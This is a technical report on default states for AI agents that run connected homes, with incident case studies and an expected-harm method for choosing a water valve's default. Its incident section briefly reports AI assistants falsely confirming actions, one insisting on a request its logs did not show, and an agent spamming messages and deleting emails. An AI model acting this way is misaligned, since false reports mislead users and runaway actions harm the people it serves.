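# Safe default states for AI agents that control household heating, locks, power and medical devices

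## What a default state is and what controls a connected home

A default state is the state a device enters or stays in when it has no valid instruction. Any device that takes commands from elsewhere has one, whether or not anybody chose it. The choice of default state has become a practical question for households because AI agents have begun to send the commands. An agent here is software, usually built on a language model, that decides what the devices in a home should do and instructs them to do it. Google's agent, Gemini for Home, opened to early users in October 2025 and has since replaced Google Assistant on the company's speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

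Suppose a household leaves home at nine on a winter weekday, and the agent turns the heating down from 20 degrees to 15, planning to turn it up again at four. At noon the internet connection fails. The agent is still running on a remote server, but its commands can't reach the house. At four the thermostat will do something without the agent, even if it only keeps its last setting of 15 degrees.

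A thermostat's behavior offline depends on its make and sometimes on a setting. The heating-control company tado° explains in *How does Offline Smart Schedule work for V3+ devices?* that these thermostats store the household's schedule and keep following it offline, even if someone has overridden it, provided the override was set to end. If the override was set to last "Until you resume schedule", the thermostat keeps the last temperature, and the house in the example stays at 15 degrees until the connection returns or someone changes the temperature at the thermostat. Siemens describes a thermostat that always runs in "Comfort" mode when it has no network connection or no valid time, so the empty house would start warming up at noon. An outage can therefore leave a house on schedule, cold or needlessly warm, regardless of how good the agent is.

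### From the agent to the valve

A command starts with the model, which often runs on a remote server, and passes through several pieces of equipment before a device responds. Home Assistant, open-source software that many households use to run their devices, first let models from Google and OpenAI control a home in its 2024.6 release. Home Assistant's developers reported in *AI agents for the smart home* that these remote models gave the best results, but they were also working towards models that run on the household's own hardware.

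The next component is the hub, a small computer in the house that keeps the list of devices and translates the agent's request into a message for one of them. The hub can also restrict the agent. For example, Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models covers only the devices the owner has exposed to it and leaves out administrative functions. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, gave their experimental agents a wider interface, with an access token the user could revoke at any time, and kept critical devices out of the test home.

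The hub passes the message to the local controller, a simple control in or beside the device that works without the agent or the internet. A thermostat's own program, for example, compares the room's temperature with the target and calls for heat or stops calling. The controller then operates the part that does the physical work, such as the relay that switches the boiler, the motor that turns a bolt, or a valve. Sensor readings travel back along the same route, so a break in it stops the agent from monitoring the house as well as controlling it. Some products have no hub and connect directly to their maker's servers, which adds a link that the household can neither see nor repair.

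When a home loses its internet connection, the app and any remote agent stop working, but the controls on the wall still work. Owners can still set the temperature on a Nest thermostat itself, for example, according to Google's *Troubleshoot your Nest thermostat is offline*. An agent that runs inside the house can also keep working if the devices accept local commands, but many do not. Fingas (2026) writes in *How to keep your smart home running* that most smart home products need a Wi-Fi connection, and only some work without the internet, through their own hubs. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez recommend running the model at home to guard against internet outages, although they ran into memory limits when they tried it and used a hosting service instead.

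Unplugging one device in the home can stop automatic heating control. In some tado° installations, a wireless temperature sensor communicates with a receiver at the boiler through a third device, the bridge. If the bridge loses power, the household can only operate the receiver by hand, according to tado°'s *What happens when the internet connection is temporarily lost?*. Owners cannot easily tell such links apart. ATew (2022), a customer writing on Google's Nest forum, had switched off the Wi-Fi before a week's holiday and asked whether the heating would follow its schedule or stay on. A reply explained that the thermostat reaches the boiler's switch over a separate short-range radio link, so a schedule set on the thermostat's own display keeps running. If that radio link had failed instead, the thermostat would have kept its schedule but could not have controlled the boiler, and the switch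 at the boiler would have needed its own default state.

When the power fails, the state a device ends up in depends on how its final component, such as a valve or relay, is built. A spring can push a valve shut, but a motorised valve without a spring stops where it is. An ordinary relay opens when its coil loses current, while a latching relay keeps its position. Software cannot change this, so a designer who wants a particular state after a power cut has to choose a component that produces it.

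The tado° help pages give conflicting accounts of what happens to changes made by hand on an offline device. One page warns that they disappear once the device is back online, while the other indicates that they reach the app when the connection returns. If the first is right, someone who came home to 15 degrees and turned the dial up could find the house cooling down again as soon as the internet recovers.

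### Uncertain, disconnected or faulty

The outage at noon is one of three situations in which a default state may take over. The agent may be uncertain, it may be disconnected, or there may be a fault in the agent, a sensor, the network or the device.

An uncertain agent is running and in contact with the house, but has no clear best action. For example, if someone says that the dining room feels like a steamer, it is unclear whether to cool the room, dry the air or open the blinds. The example comes from *SMH-Bench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. Its agents could check the state of rooms and devices before acting, and for some requests the correct response was to ask the user a question. Ambiguity reduces accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. In one of the benchmark's two test settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, succeeded on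 95% of plain commands and 73% of ambiguous requests; in the other, it succeeded on 94% and 92%. When choosing a default, it matters that an uncertain agent can still read another sensor, ask someone a question, or take a small step that is easy to reverse.

A disconnected agent has none of these. Even if it is right about what the house needs, no rule in its instructions will help, because the instructions are on the agent's side of the lost connection. Whatever is going to happen at four o'clock must already be stored in the house's thermostat or hub, along with a way to detect that the agent is out of contact. The usual methods are regular messages that show the agent is still there and commands that expire unless the agent renews them.

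Faults are harder because they can leave everything looking normal. If the temperature sensor sticks at 21 degrees while the room is at 12, the agent leaves the heating off, even though its connection is working. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al.) provides the standard vocabulary for this. It separates signaled failures, where a warning accompanies the loss of service, from unsignaled ones, and notes that the detecting mechanism can itself fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss. Language models are prone to unsignaled failures. Home Assistant's developers wrote in 2024 that a model which has made something up will "present its hallucination as the truth", leaving the user to find out. An agent that has not detected a fault will not ask for help, so catching the fault takes a check that does not depend on the agent, such as a second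 sensor or a temperature limit in the local controller.

Confusing the three leads to the wrong remedy. If a designer treats a disconnection as uncertainty, the agent asks a question that nobody in the house receives. If a designer treats every fault as a disconnection, a stuck sensor makes the thermostat drop the agent's commands and return to its own schedule, which relies on the same sensor. One condition can also look like another. According to Google's support page, a Nest thermostat with a low battery stays off the Wi-Fi to save power; on older models this happens below 3.6 volts, and the thermostat does not reconnect until it is back at 3.8. To the agent this looks like a network problem, but the cause is the thermostat's power supply.

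An agent may not be able to work out the right response to a failure itself. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models, chosen partly for low cost, on scenarios that included cloud outages, disagreeing sensors and split networks. They scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer, with 100% a perfect match. No combination of model and method averaged above 49%, whereas the best reached 90% on ordinary requests involving several devices. The failure test had only 25 scenarios and margins of error of up to ten points either way, and stronger models might do better. But a better model would not help in the noon outage, because the agent could not deliver its answer.

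### Five candidate defaults

Designers can choose from five basic states or responses for any device that stops receiving valid instructions. The example of the thermostat left at 15 degrees shows how much these options differ.

- Switch off. The heating stops and the house drifts towards the outdoor temperature. This is simple to build, often with nothing more than a spring or a relay, and it suits equipment whose main danger lies in running.
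- Hold last state. The device keeps doing whatever it was last told, which here means 15 degrees indefinitely. The safety-engineering firm exida lists the idea in its glossary as "fail in place/last".
- Go to a fixed fallback setting. Siemens's "Comfort" mode is one. The setting takes no account of what the agent wanted or of the time of day, which makes it predictable and sometimes wasteful.
- Return to the local controller's own program. A tado° thermostat that picks up its stored schedule does this, and the house is warm by evening if the schedule is any good. The program has to exist beforehand and somebody has to keep it up to date, a chore that households with a capable agent may well neglect.
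- Hand over to a person. Google's Gemini app already does this for some security devices: it will not unlock a door, and instead opens the Google Home app or gives a link to it, where the user can control the device, as Google explains. Handing over presumes that a person is awake, reachable and able to act, and until that person acts the device still needs one of the other defaults.

A single device can have several of these default states. During an outage, the tado° thermostat follows its own program or holds its last state, depending on the duration someone chose for an override. Few owners probably think of that setting as a choice about outages.

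### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational

Engineers have a small set of terms for how equipment behaves after a failure, but they use them inconsistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed usage in their field and found overlapping and contradictory definitions.

Fail-safe generally means failing into the state that does least harm. For example, if a spring closes a gas valve when the power fails, the house loses heat but no unburnt gas escapes. Stolte and colleagues define the term more strictly, as ceasing the normal function and moving to a well-defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. They also cite a caution from nuclear engineering that applies well to the home, that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure. The spring protects against a power cut but not against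 dirt that holds the valve open.

For locks, "fail-safe" has a narrower meaning. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. An electric front-door lock is fail-secure if it keeps the door locked from the street during a power cut, even if people inside can still leave by turning the handle. A fail-safe lock does not always fail in the least harmful way. On a medicine cabinet, it would let a small child open the cabinet during a power cut. The general definition of *fail safe* in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also allows for security failures. It describes a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to property and life, but adds that the failure "still might cause a security compromise".

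Fail-operational means continuing the essential function after a fault, perhaps in reduced form. A heating system that loses its agent but keeps warming the house on the thermostat's own schedule is fail-operational with respect to that loss. Stolte and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires full performance, and they call anything less fail-degraded. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom they quote, requires only "a minimal level of service". This looser definition fits a home better, where 14 degrees may be enough to protect the people and the pipes. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems* lists the gas thermostats in most home furnaces as fail-operational, but warns that this mode is sometimes unsafe. It is unsafe, for example, for a heater to keep running on a false temperature reading.

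### Doing nothing

An agent that is uncertain may send no command, and a manufacturer that has not considered outages may build no response to them. In either case, the device usually holds its last state while conditions in the house change. Rooms lose heat, batteries run down, and people come home or go to bed, so doing nothing can look more cautious than it is.

The effect of holding the last state depends on which command was in force when the connection failed. In *Develop a "basic backup schedule" mode*, a thread on tado°'s customer forum, an owner described a heating schedule of 20 degrees until nine in the morning and 18 after that. If the connection failed at 8:59, the target stayed at 20, and the boiler went on heating an empty house at the owner's expense. The company has since released a backup schedule. In the noon outage, the same default would leave the family in a cold house.

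Avižienis et al. count failing to act when one should as a fault, just like acting wrongly, and call it an omission fault. Google's instructions for Gemini similarly warn users not to rely on it for requests that could cause injury "if they fail to start or stop". For example, a heater can hurt someone by failing to turn on or off.

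## How connected homes have failed

Most public reports of failures in connected homes involve ordinary software or cloud services, and very few involve a decision by an AI agent. They are still useful evidence about default states, because a device that stops receiving valid instructions goes to the same state whether a language model or a simple timer was sending them. Four kinds of failure recur: a device keeps a setting that has become harmful, a device stops working altogether, the manual override fails along with the device, or an assistant reports that an action succeeded when it did not.

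### Beds that held their last setting

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools a bed to between 55 and 110°F (13 and 43°C), and a motorised base that raises and lowers the bed. The company's Autopilot service adjusts both during the night, using software on remote servers. Those servers depended on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which had a major outage on 20 October 2025.

The outage began with a timing error in the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of an AWS database, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. One program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but it was so delayed that it ended up overwriting an even newer list. Another program then deleted the old list, which left the database with no address until engineers fixed it manually. A household agent could make a similar mistake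 if it read a sensor and waited too long before acting on the reading.

The disruption started shortly before 3 a.m. on the US East Coast and lasted more than 14 hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* reports that the beds stayed "stuck at prior settings", so a warm bed stayed warm and a raised base stayed raised. But BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted a customer who wrote that one side of the bed "set itself to 110 f and won't turn down", which would mean the temperature had changed by itself.

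Holding the last state mattered more because sleepers could not change it. Harding (2025), in *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*, pointed out that the Pod's buttons for adjusting the temperature without a phone also need an internet connection. One owner described tapping them repeatedly in the night and learning only in the morning why they did not work. Another unplugged the bed, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. Unplugging a bed stops the heating but presumably leaves a raised base where it is. Customers reported lost sleep, sweating and alarms that did not go off, and the outage would have been worse for someone who could not get out of bed unaided.

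Eight Sleep began shipping a fix the next day. The company's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a Backup Mode in which the phone app controls the bed directly over Bluetooth. It starts automatically when a bed has been without Wi-Fi for five minutes. In a cloud outage, however, Eight Sleep's staff have to switch it on for the affected beds, so users depend on them to notice the problem.

Backup Mode lets owners control the bed again, but it does little to change what the bed does without their input. Autopilot stops adjusting the bed, and a bed that was due to warm up at bedtime stays off until its owner turns it on. A sleeper who gets too hot still has to wake up and find a phone, which would be unnecessary if the bed returned to a mild temperature after losing contact.

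The company had some warning from an outage in June 2025, after which a customer said Eight Sleep had told him it was working on an offline mode. Harding suggests the company delayed because a bed that works well offline makes the Autopilot subscription harder to sell.

### Updates that disabled thermostats and locks

Local control would have let the sleepers cool their beds, but it would not have helped owners of Nest thermostats in January 2016, because the local controller itself failed. Nest had sent out a software update in December with a bug that took about two weeks to appear. The bug drained the batteries and left many thermostats unable to control the heating, according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). A thermostat without power cannot follow a stored schedule or enforce a minimum temperature.

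The journalist Nick Bilton had set his Nest thermostat to 70°F (21°C) overnight, but when a crying baby woke him at four in the morning, the thermostat was off and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C). *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, his account in NDTV, describes the official nine-step repair. Owners had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it over USB for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and charge it again for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to anyone who could not manage this.

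Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* noted that owners could not make the repair through the app. A family on holiday could therefore do nothing about a house whose pipes might freeze. An AI agent could not have helped either, because someone had to connect a cable by hand. The incident happened almost eleven years ago and is weak evidence of how reliable current Nest thermostats are, but any controller that relies on a battery and receives software updates could fail in the same way.

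In August 2017, the door lock manufacturer LockState sent its 6000i locks software meant for a different model, the 7000i. The update disabled the electronics in the locks of more than 500 customers, the company told Threatpost (2017). It also disconnected the locks from LockState's servers, so the company could not send a correction.

Reports differ on what state the locks ended up in. Threatpost reported that they could not be locked. Ilascu (2017) wrote in *Smart Locks Receive Bad Update; Hundreds Taken Offline* that they went back to a "purely mechanical condition", which suggests that they still worked with a key. The difference matters when judging the default, because a door that will not lock exposes the house to intruders, while a lock that only accepts a key shuts out people who rely on a code. The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe what a lock does when it loses power,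 so neither covers these locks, which had power but the wrong software.

Many owners could still use the physical key that came with the lock. The key was less help to hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental service, which had recommended the lock so that they could give guests a code remotely. A guest with only a code had no other way to open the door. To get the lock fixed, customers could mail its back part to LockState and get it back in five to seven days, or wait 14 to 18 days for a replacement, according to Gizmodo's *Smart Locks Used by Airbnb Get Bricked by Software Update*.

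Both updates damaged the means of repairing the devices and reached many homes at once. Sending the update to a few devices first would probably have exposed the LockState error, because the locks failed to reconnect after receiving it. The same precaution would have caught the Nest bug only if the company had waited more than two weeks before updating everyone else.

### Successes that did not occur

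In September 2026, people who used Google's Gemini on their watches found that it would say it had switched a light or an air conditioner on or off when it had not. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) is based on dozens of Reddit complaints from owners of several brands of watch. The same requests worked from a phone or a smart speaker, which suggests that the fault lay somewhere between the watch and the devices, not in the model's understanding of the request.

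Each device stayed as it was, so the default was again to hold the last state. The owner had several working overrides, including the Google Home app on the same watch, but no reason to use them. This is a nuisance when the device is a lamp, but someone who asks the watch to turn off a heater and then leaves the house may not find out for hours that it is still on. The articles on the fault mention no injuries or damage. Google has since said it fixed the problem (Horne, 2026, *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*).

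Two other failures of Google's voice control misled people less. In July 2026 some speakers stopped controlling Nest thermostats, but they answered, "Sorry, I can't reach the Nest Thermostat right now." McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats* that the app still worked, so owners who heard that message could use it instead. In September, Gemini began refusing home commands that some drivers had been giving for months, explaining that it could not control such devices "through Google Maps while driving". Drivers who had asked it to turn on the air conditioning at home therefore knew that it was still off.

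The thermostat and the watch had much the same underlying problem, a command that did not reach the device. The false confirmation was a separate fault, which a designer can prevent by letting the assistant report success only after the device has reported its new state, because the command's outcome is unknown until then.

### How often the agent was at fault

Ordinary software caused the bed, thermostat and lock failures, not decisions by an AI agent. The AI Incident Database still lists the bed failure as an AI incident, and its automatic classification gives AI as the main cause. Eight Sleep does use a machine-learning program to set temperatures, but the beds failed because they lost contact with the servers, and they would have failed the same way if the servers had run a simple timer instead. Anyone who counts entries in such a database will therefore overestimate how often AI decisions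 go wrong in homes.

In the watch failure, an ordinary software fault probably broke the connection, but the assistant gave the false confirmation. Reliable reports of an agent choosing a harmful household action are scarce. The closest case from 2026 came in January, when a user of Alexa Plus, Amazon's AI assistant, complained that it had turned on a lamp without being asked. When challenged, the assistant insisted that the conversation history showed a request at 8:38 p.m., while admitting that its logs contained no such command, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user*. TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’* reported that other users described similar experiences in replies on Reddit.

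The harm was trivial, and the evidence does not establish what happened. The assistant may have invented the request or misheard a conversation or a television. Its own explanation was contradictory, so it does not help. A household that wants to know why a heater came on at night needs the hub to log each command and its sender, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

Better-documented agent failures have mostly involved messages and files. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to his messaging account in early 2026, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The OECD incident page *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes a case in which the same software deleted emails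 until someone intervened. Neither case involved household equipment, though an agent that repeated actions as Boyd's did might have locked and unlocked a front door hundreds of times.

The shortage of household cases is weak evidence of safety, because few homes have given a capable general-purpose agent wide control for long. In June 2026, a journalist connecting Anthropic's model Claude to his home controller was still unusual enough to be the subject of an article, *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* (Bhutani, 2026). He wanted Claude to check his devices and write automation scripts, among other chores. A faulty script would keep running after the agent disconnected, and the owner might well report it as a broken automation without mentioning AI.

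### What incident reports leave out

Press reports and complaints rarely give the number of devices that could have failed, so they cannot show how common a failure is. More than four million people reported problems during the AWS outage, according to BNN Bloomberg, but that figure includes every service that went down, and the press reports do not give a number for beds. Nest announced that it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of some group. The Register described that group as Nest's thermostats, Bilton as its customers, and Engadget as its affected customers. None of these readings gives the number of homes that lost heating.

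LockState is a partial exception. Its chief executive said the update had disabled about 8% of the locks that received it. Even here, complaints were a poor measure of the failure's scale. LockState counted about 200 Airbnb customers among those affected, but Airbnb told Gizmodo that fewer than five hosts had contacted it. Many of the others may have contacted LockState directly, and some may have used a physical key and told nobody.

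The causes of failures can be as hard to establish as their numbers. In December 2015, a few weeks before the battery failures, the journalist Stacey Higginbotham found that her Nest thermostat was raising the heat at night from 68°F to 76°F (20 to 24°C), the temperature she used for air conditioning in summer. Higginbotham (2016) recounts in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* that Nest first blamed the link to her garage-door opener, which could not set a temperature. She disconnected it, but the heat came on again a few nights later. Nest then blamed her fitness tracker, and the problem stopped after she disconnected that too.

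Another owner had the same fault on some of his five thermostats, none of which was connected to such a garage-door opener. He also ran a company whose app could read Nest temperatures but not change them, and Nest had told one of his customers that the app was responsible. About two months after he raised this with Nest, he was still waiting for an explanation. An agent in a home like this would be another possible source of commands, and it too could be blamed for a fault.

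The reports also overrepresent failures that people notice immediately. A hot bed wakes its owner, who complains online the same night. If a thermostat keeps a room two degrees too warm for a month, the owner may notice only a larger bill. A false confirmation stays hidden unless someone checks the device. The AI Incident Database generally adds an incident only after someone has reported it elsewhere, so it also misses failures that nobody noticed. Designers can use these incidents as test cases, but they cannot rank default states by how often each one has made the news.

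## Choosing a default by comparing harms

Incident reports cannot show which default state is best, so a designer has to estimate in advance what each state would cost in a particular home. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the states the device could go to.
2. List the faults that could put it there.
3. Estimate how much harm each state would do under each fault as time passes.
4. Find each state's grace period, the time between entering the state and the first serious harm from staying in it.
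5. Choose a state.
6. Record what evidence would change the choice.

A motorised valve on a home's water main, for example, can do harm in either position. If it is open, a burst pipe can flood the house, and if it is closed, the household has no running water. The costs below are illustrative unless a source is named.

The valve could stay open, close, hold its last position, or follow its own program. *Automatic Water Shut-off Valves*, by the engineer McClure, describes a common rule that closes the valve once water has flowed at more than 10% of the full rate for 15 minutes. A washing machine exceeds that rate, but not for that long. The list of faults includes a lost internet connection, a power cut, a moisture sensor that gives false alarms, and an agent that is unsure whether anyone is home. It should also include a burst pipe, which largely determines how much harm each position would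 do.

### Listing the faults

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering method for listing faults and their consequences. A team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. The US Department of Energy's *Limitations of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2004) estimates that an hour is enough for two to four pieces of equipment. At that rate, a house with 20 connected devices would take five to ten hours.

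*Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024) describes the version of the method used at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The analyst traces each failure's effects at three levels. If the motor on a water shutoff valve seizes, the local effect is that the valve cannot close. At the next level, water keeps flowing to a burst pipe, and the ultimate effect is a flooded kitchen. The analyst then rates the failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood, for severity and for how hard it is to detect or prevent, and multiplies the ratings. A seized valve might get 2 for likelihood, 4 for severity and 5 for detection, because nobody tries the valve until there is a leak, which would give it a score of 40 out of a possible 125.

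A designer can use the score to decide which failures to deal with first, but not to choose a default. FMEA examines what a fault would do to one design, whereas choosing a default means comparing what the same fault would do under several designs. The ratings are also too coarse for that comparison. A fatal failure rated 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood scores the same as a trivial one rated 1 and 5, if both are equally hard to detect. The international standard for FMEA, from IEC (2018), covers software and human action as well as hardware, but gives no specific guidance on safety applications.

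### Calculating expected harm

A default's expected harm is the average of what it would cost under each fault, weighted by how likely each fault is. In symbols:

H(d) = Σ P(f | e) × E[L(d, f, T)]

Here d is the default, f is a fault and e is the evidence available. P(f | e) is the probability of the fault given that evidence. L(d, f, T) is the loss from default d under fault f if the device stays in that state for time T. Nobody knows T in advance, so E averages over the possible lengths of the outage, and Σ sums over all the faults. The faults on the list must not overlap, so two faults that happen together need their own entry. The list also needs an entry for a lost connection in an otherwise normal house.

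Suppose a house has one leak every ten years, which does $10,000 of damage. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so leaving the valve open costs an average of about $0.11 an hour. Suppose also that the household would pay $5 to avoid an hour without water while at home. When people are at home and nothing suggests a leak, closing the valve costs more than 40 times as much as leaving it open. When everyone is away, nobody needs the water, so the agent should close the valve.

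Published figures give a rough check on both guesses. FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023), from the US disaster agency, puts the cost to residents of losing their water at $74.38 per person per day, or about $7.75 an hour for an average household of 2.5 people. FEMA produced the figure for its own grant programs and does not endorse other uses. According to *Know Your Flow and Curb Water Waste* (2026), a guide from the US environmental agency, EPA, 1.5% of homeowners made an insurance claim for water damage or freezing from 2019 to 2023, at an average of $15,400. If 1.5% is the yearly rate, claims average less than $0.03 an hour per homeowner, and even less if it covers all five years. Insurance claims miss some leaks, but both checks strengthen the case for leaving the valve open while people are home.

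A leak alarm changes the probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the alarm is real and that a real leak does $500 of damage an hour. Leaving the valve open now costs $150 an hour on average, so it should close whether or not anyone is home. The hourly costs are:

| Situation | Valve open | Valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| People at home, no alarm | $0.11 | $5 |
| House empty, no alarm | $0.11 | about $0 |
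| People at home, leak alarm | $150 | $5 |
| House empty, leak alarm | $150 | about $0 |

The 30% is a guess, but a much lower figure would lead to the same choice. Closing the valve in an occupied home is worthwhile as long as the chance of a real leak is above 1%, because 1% of $500 is $5. The chance could be lower than that with a sensor that often gives false alarms. If it detects the one real leak in ten years but also gives a false alarm every month, only one alarm in 121 is real, or 0.8%. EPA warns that high humidity can set off a moisture sensor if nobody has adjusted its sensitivity. A log of past alarms is therefore the evidence most likely to change this choice.

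A real leak doesn't always justify closing the main valve either. A toilet with a stuck fill valve can waste up to $1,400 of water a month, or about $2 an hour, according to the EPA. If the water is going down the drain and people are home, it is less harmful to leave the main open until someone turns off the toilet's own supply.

The controller may also be unsure whether anyone is home. With no alarm, the expected cost of closing the valve is $5 an hour times the chance that someone is there. This is below $0.11 only when that chance is about 2% or less, so the valve should stay open unless the house is almost certainly empty.

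### How long each state is safe

Hourly averages don't show how quickly some harms grow. A leak that does $500 of damage an hour reaches $10,000 in 20 hours. People at home would usually notice it sooner, but in an empty house it runs until somebody returns. A longer absence makes a leak more likely and gives it longer to run, so the expected damage grows with the square of the time away. With the valve open, the expected damage is about $1.60 for a one-day absence and about $320 for a two-week absence, which is nearly 200 times as much damage for 14 times as long away.

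For the same reason, a designer should not calculate the harm from the average length of an outage. Suppose nine out of ten internet outages last two hours and the tenth lasts 82 hours, for an average of ten hours. In an empty house with the valve open, the expected leak damage is almost seven times what a ten-hour outage would cause, and nearly all of it comes from the 82-hour outage.

These estimates also show how long the owner has to act, which is called the grace period. The term comes from nuclear engineering. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines it as the time for which a safety function continues without any action by staff. According to the paper, calculating it requires a list of the accidents to consider and a numerical limit on the harm. For the valve, the limit might be $100. An open valve causes that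 much harm in the 12 minutes after a pipe bursts, while a closed valve in an occupied home takes 20 hours. An owner who needs an hour to get home therefore has enough time only if the valve is closed.

The 20 hours is approximate, because the first few hours without water are easier than the later ones. A household can extend the grace period by storing water. FEMA's calculation assumes a person needs at least 6.6 gallons (25 liters) a day for drinking and basic sanitation.

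The time it takes to detect a fault also matters. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines a similar measure that starts when the failure occurs, so it includes the time before the equipment responds. Under the 15-minute rule that McClure describes, a burst pipe would do $125 of damage before the valve began to close. To keep damage within $100, a designer would need a shorter delay or a moisture sensor near the likely leaks.

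### What else needs the water

Closing the valve may also cut off equipment that needs a constant water supply, a harm not counted so far. McClure advises against connecting fire-suppression systems or boilers to the pipe that the valve controls. The insurer Chubb warns that the motors of some older recirculating pumps can burn out, and suggests a relay to switch the pumps off.

Domestic fire sprinklers are the most serious case. The US standard for home sprinklers requires a warning sign next to the main valve. The sign, as quoted by the City of Keller, Texas, prohibits adding automatic shut-off valves unless a fire protection specialist has reviewed the system. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the same pipes supply the taps and the sprinklers in a multipurpose system. Closing the main valve would then cut off both. A flow monitor might also classify a working sprinkler's flow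 as a burst pipe and shut off the water during a fire.

In a house with separate sprinkler pipes, an installer can put the valve on the branch that serves only the taps and appliances. A multipurpose system has no such branch, so the main should stay open by default unless the specialist approves another arrangement. A leak alarm can still alert the household, and someone can close the valve by hand after checking that there is no fire.

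### Where the calculation can go wrong

Storms can cause several faults at once. Suppose the power fails on one day in 100 and a pipe bursts on one day in 3,650. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about once in a thousand years. But a winter power cut can stop the heating and freeze the pipes, so a burst pipe is much more likely on a day without power. The same storm may cut the internet connection that would have carried the alarm.

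DOE notes that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) concentrates on single failures and is inefficient at finding combinations that cause accidents. Lindsey's ground rules assume one failure at a time and exclude weather and infrastructure problems, although a later step looks for failures with a shared cause. For a home, a designer should add "winter storm with no power, internet or heating" to the list as a single fault and estimate its harms separately.

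Comparing harms can change the default. Suppose a family is asleep in a freezing house and a burst pipe would cost $10,000. Closing the water valve for 12 hours costs $60, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a burst that night is above 0.6%. The pipes may still freeze, but much less water will escape. However, the motor needs power to close the valve, and the EPA recommends a battery for any leak device that must work during a power cut.

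Rare deaths cause a different problem, because a small error in their probability can reverse the result. FEMA values a statistical life at $12.5 million, a figure meant for weighing small changes in risk across many people. Suppose a default saves a household $50 a year in leak damage but slightly raises the risk that someone dies in a fire. The default looks worthwhile if the added risk is one in a million per year, which costs $12.50, but looks like a mistake if it is one in 100,000, which costs $125, and no household's records could show which probability is right.

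A cutoff for unlikely events can make this worse. Lindsey's handbook classes a failure with a probability of 0.1% or less as not credible, but a 0.1% chance of a death has an expected cost of $12,500 on FEMA's scale. It is safer to rule out any state that could plausibly kill someone and then choose among the rest by expected harm. If every state carries such a risk, the device probably needs backup equipment that keeps it working.

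The other probabilities are guesses too, but some affect the decision more than others. The response to a leak alarm stays the same whether the chance of a real leak is 5% or 50%. Closing the valve because the house seems empty makes sense only if the agent is right that it's empty roughly 98% of the time. An agent may report that it is 98% sure, but nobody should rely on that number without checking how often the agent has been right before.

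### Other ways to choose

When a designer has no reasonable estimate of the probabilities, one alternative is to choose the state whose worst case is least bad. The designer can take the worst cases from an FMEA, since DOE has the team estimate each failure's consequences as if every protection had also failed. The rule makes sense for a new device with no track record, especially if one of the outcomes would be intolerable. It is too cautious for the valve. A flood is worse than a few days without water, so in a house without sprinklers the rule would cut off the family's water every time the internet failed, and they would probably disable the valve within a month.

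Another option is to choose the state that is easiest to reverse, which works well when better information will arrive soon. If a leak alarm sounds and someone can check the kitchen floor within ten minutes, closing the water valve while they check costs less than $1, and the household can reopen it in seconds. Water damage is much harder to undo. But a state is only reversible if someone in the house can change it, and the Eight Sleep owners whose buttons stopped working could not do so. The valve therefore needs a handle that works without the agent, the internet or power.

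A staged default moves through several states as time passes. It is useful when a state is safe at first but its grace period is likely to end before anyone restores the connection. If the valve loses contact with the agent while people are home, its controller could leave it open unless the flow rule detects a leak. The controller could also close the valve after 24 hours without water use, since the house is then probably empty. It should not reopen the valve by itself after a leak alarm, because that could restart a flood.

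Closing the valve in stages requires more parts to work after the fault, including a clock, a flow sensor and a powered motor. The IAEA calls equipment fail-safe only if its failure leads directly to a safe condition, so a valve that has to wait for a timer and then run its motor does not qualify. If the power fails and the valve has no battery or spring, it stops at whatever stage it had reached. A household going on holiday should therefore have the valve closed as it leaves, instead of relying on a later stage to close it.

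## Noticing a lost or faulty agent and handing over to local control

Something in the house has to detect that the agent is gone before a water valve can switch to its default state. A disconnected agent cannot report this, so the valve or a local controller beside it has to infer it from a lack of messages. Engineers mostly use heartbeats, time-limited commands and watchdog timers for this.

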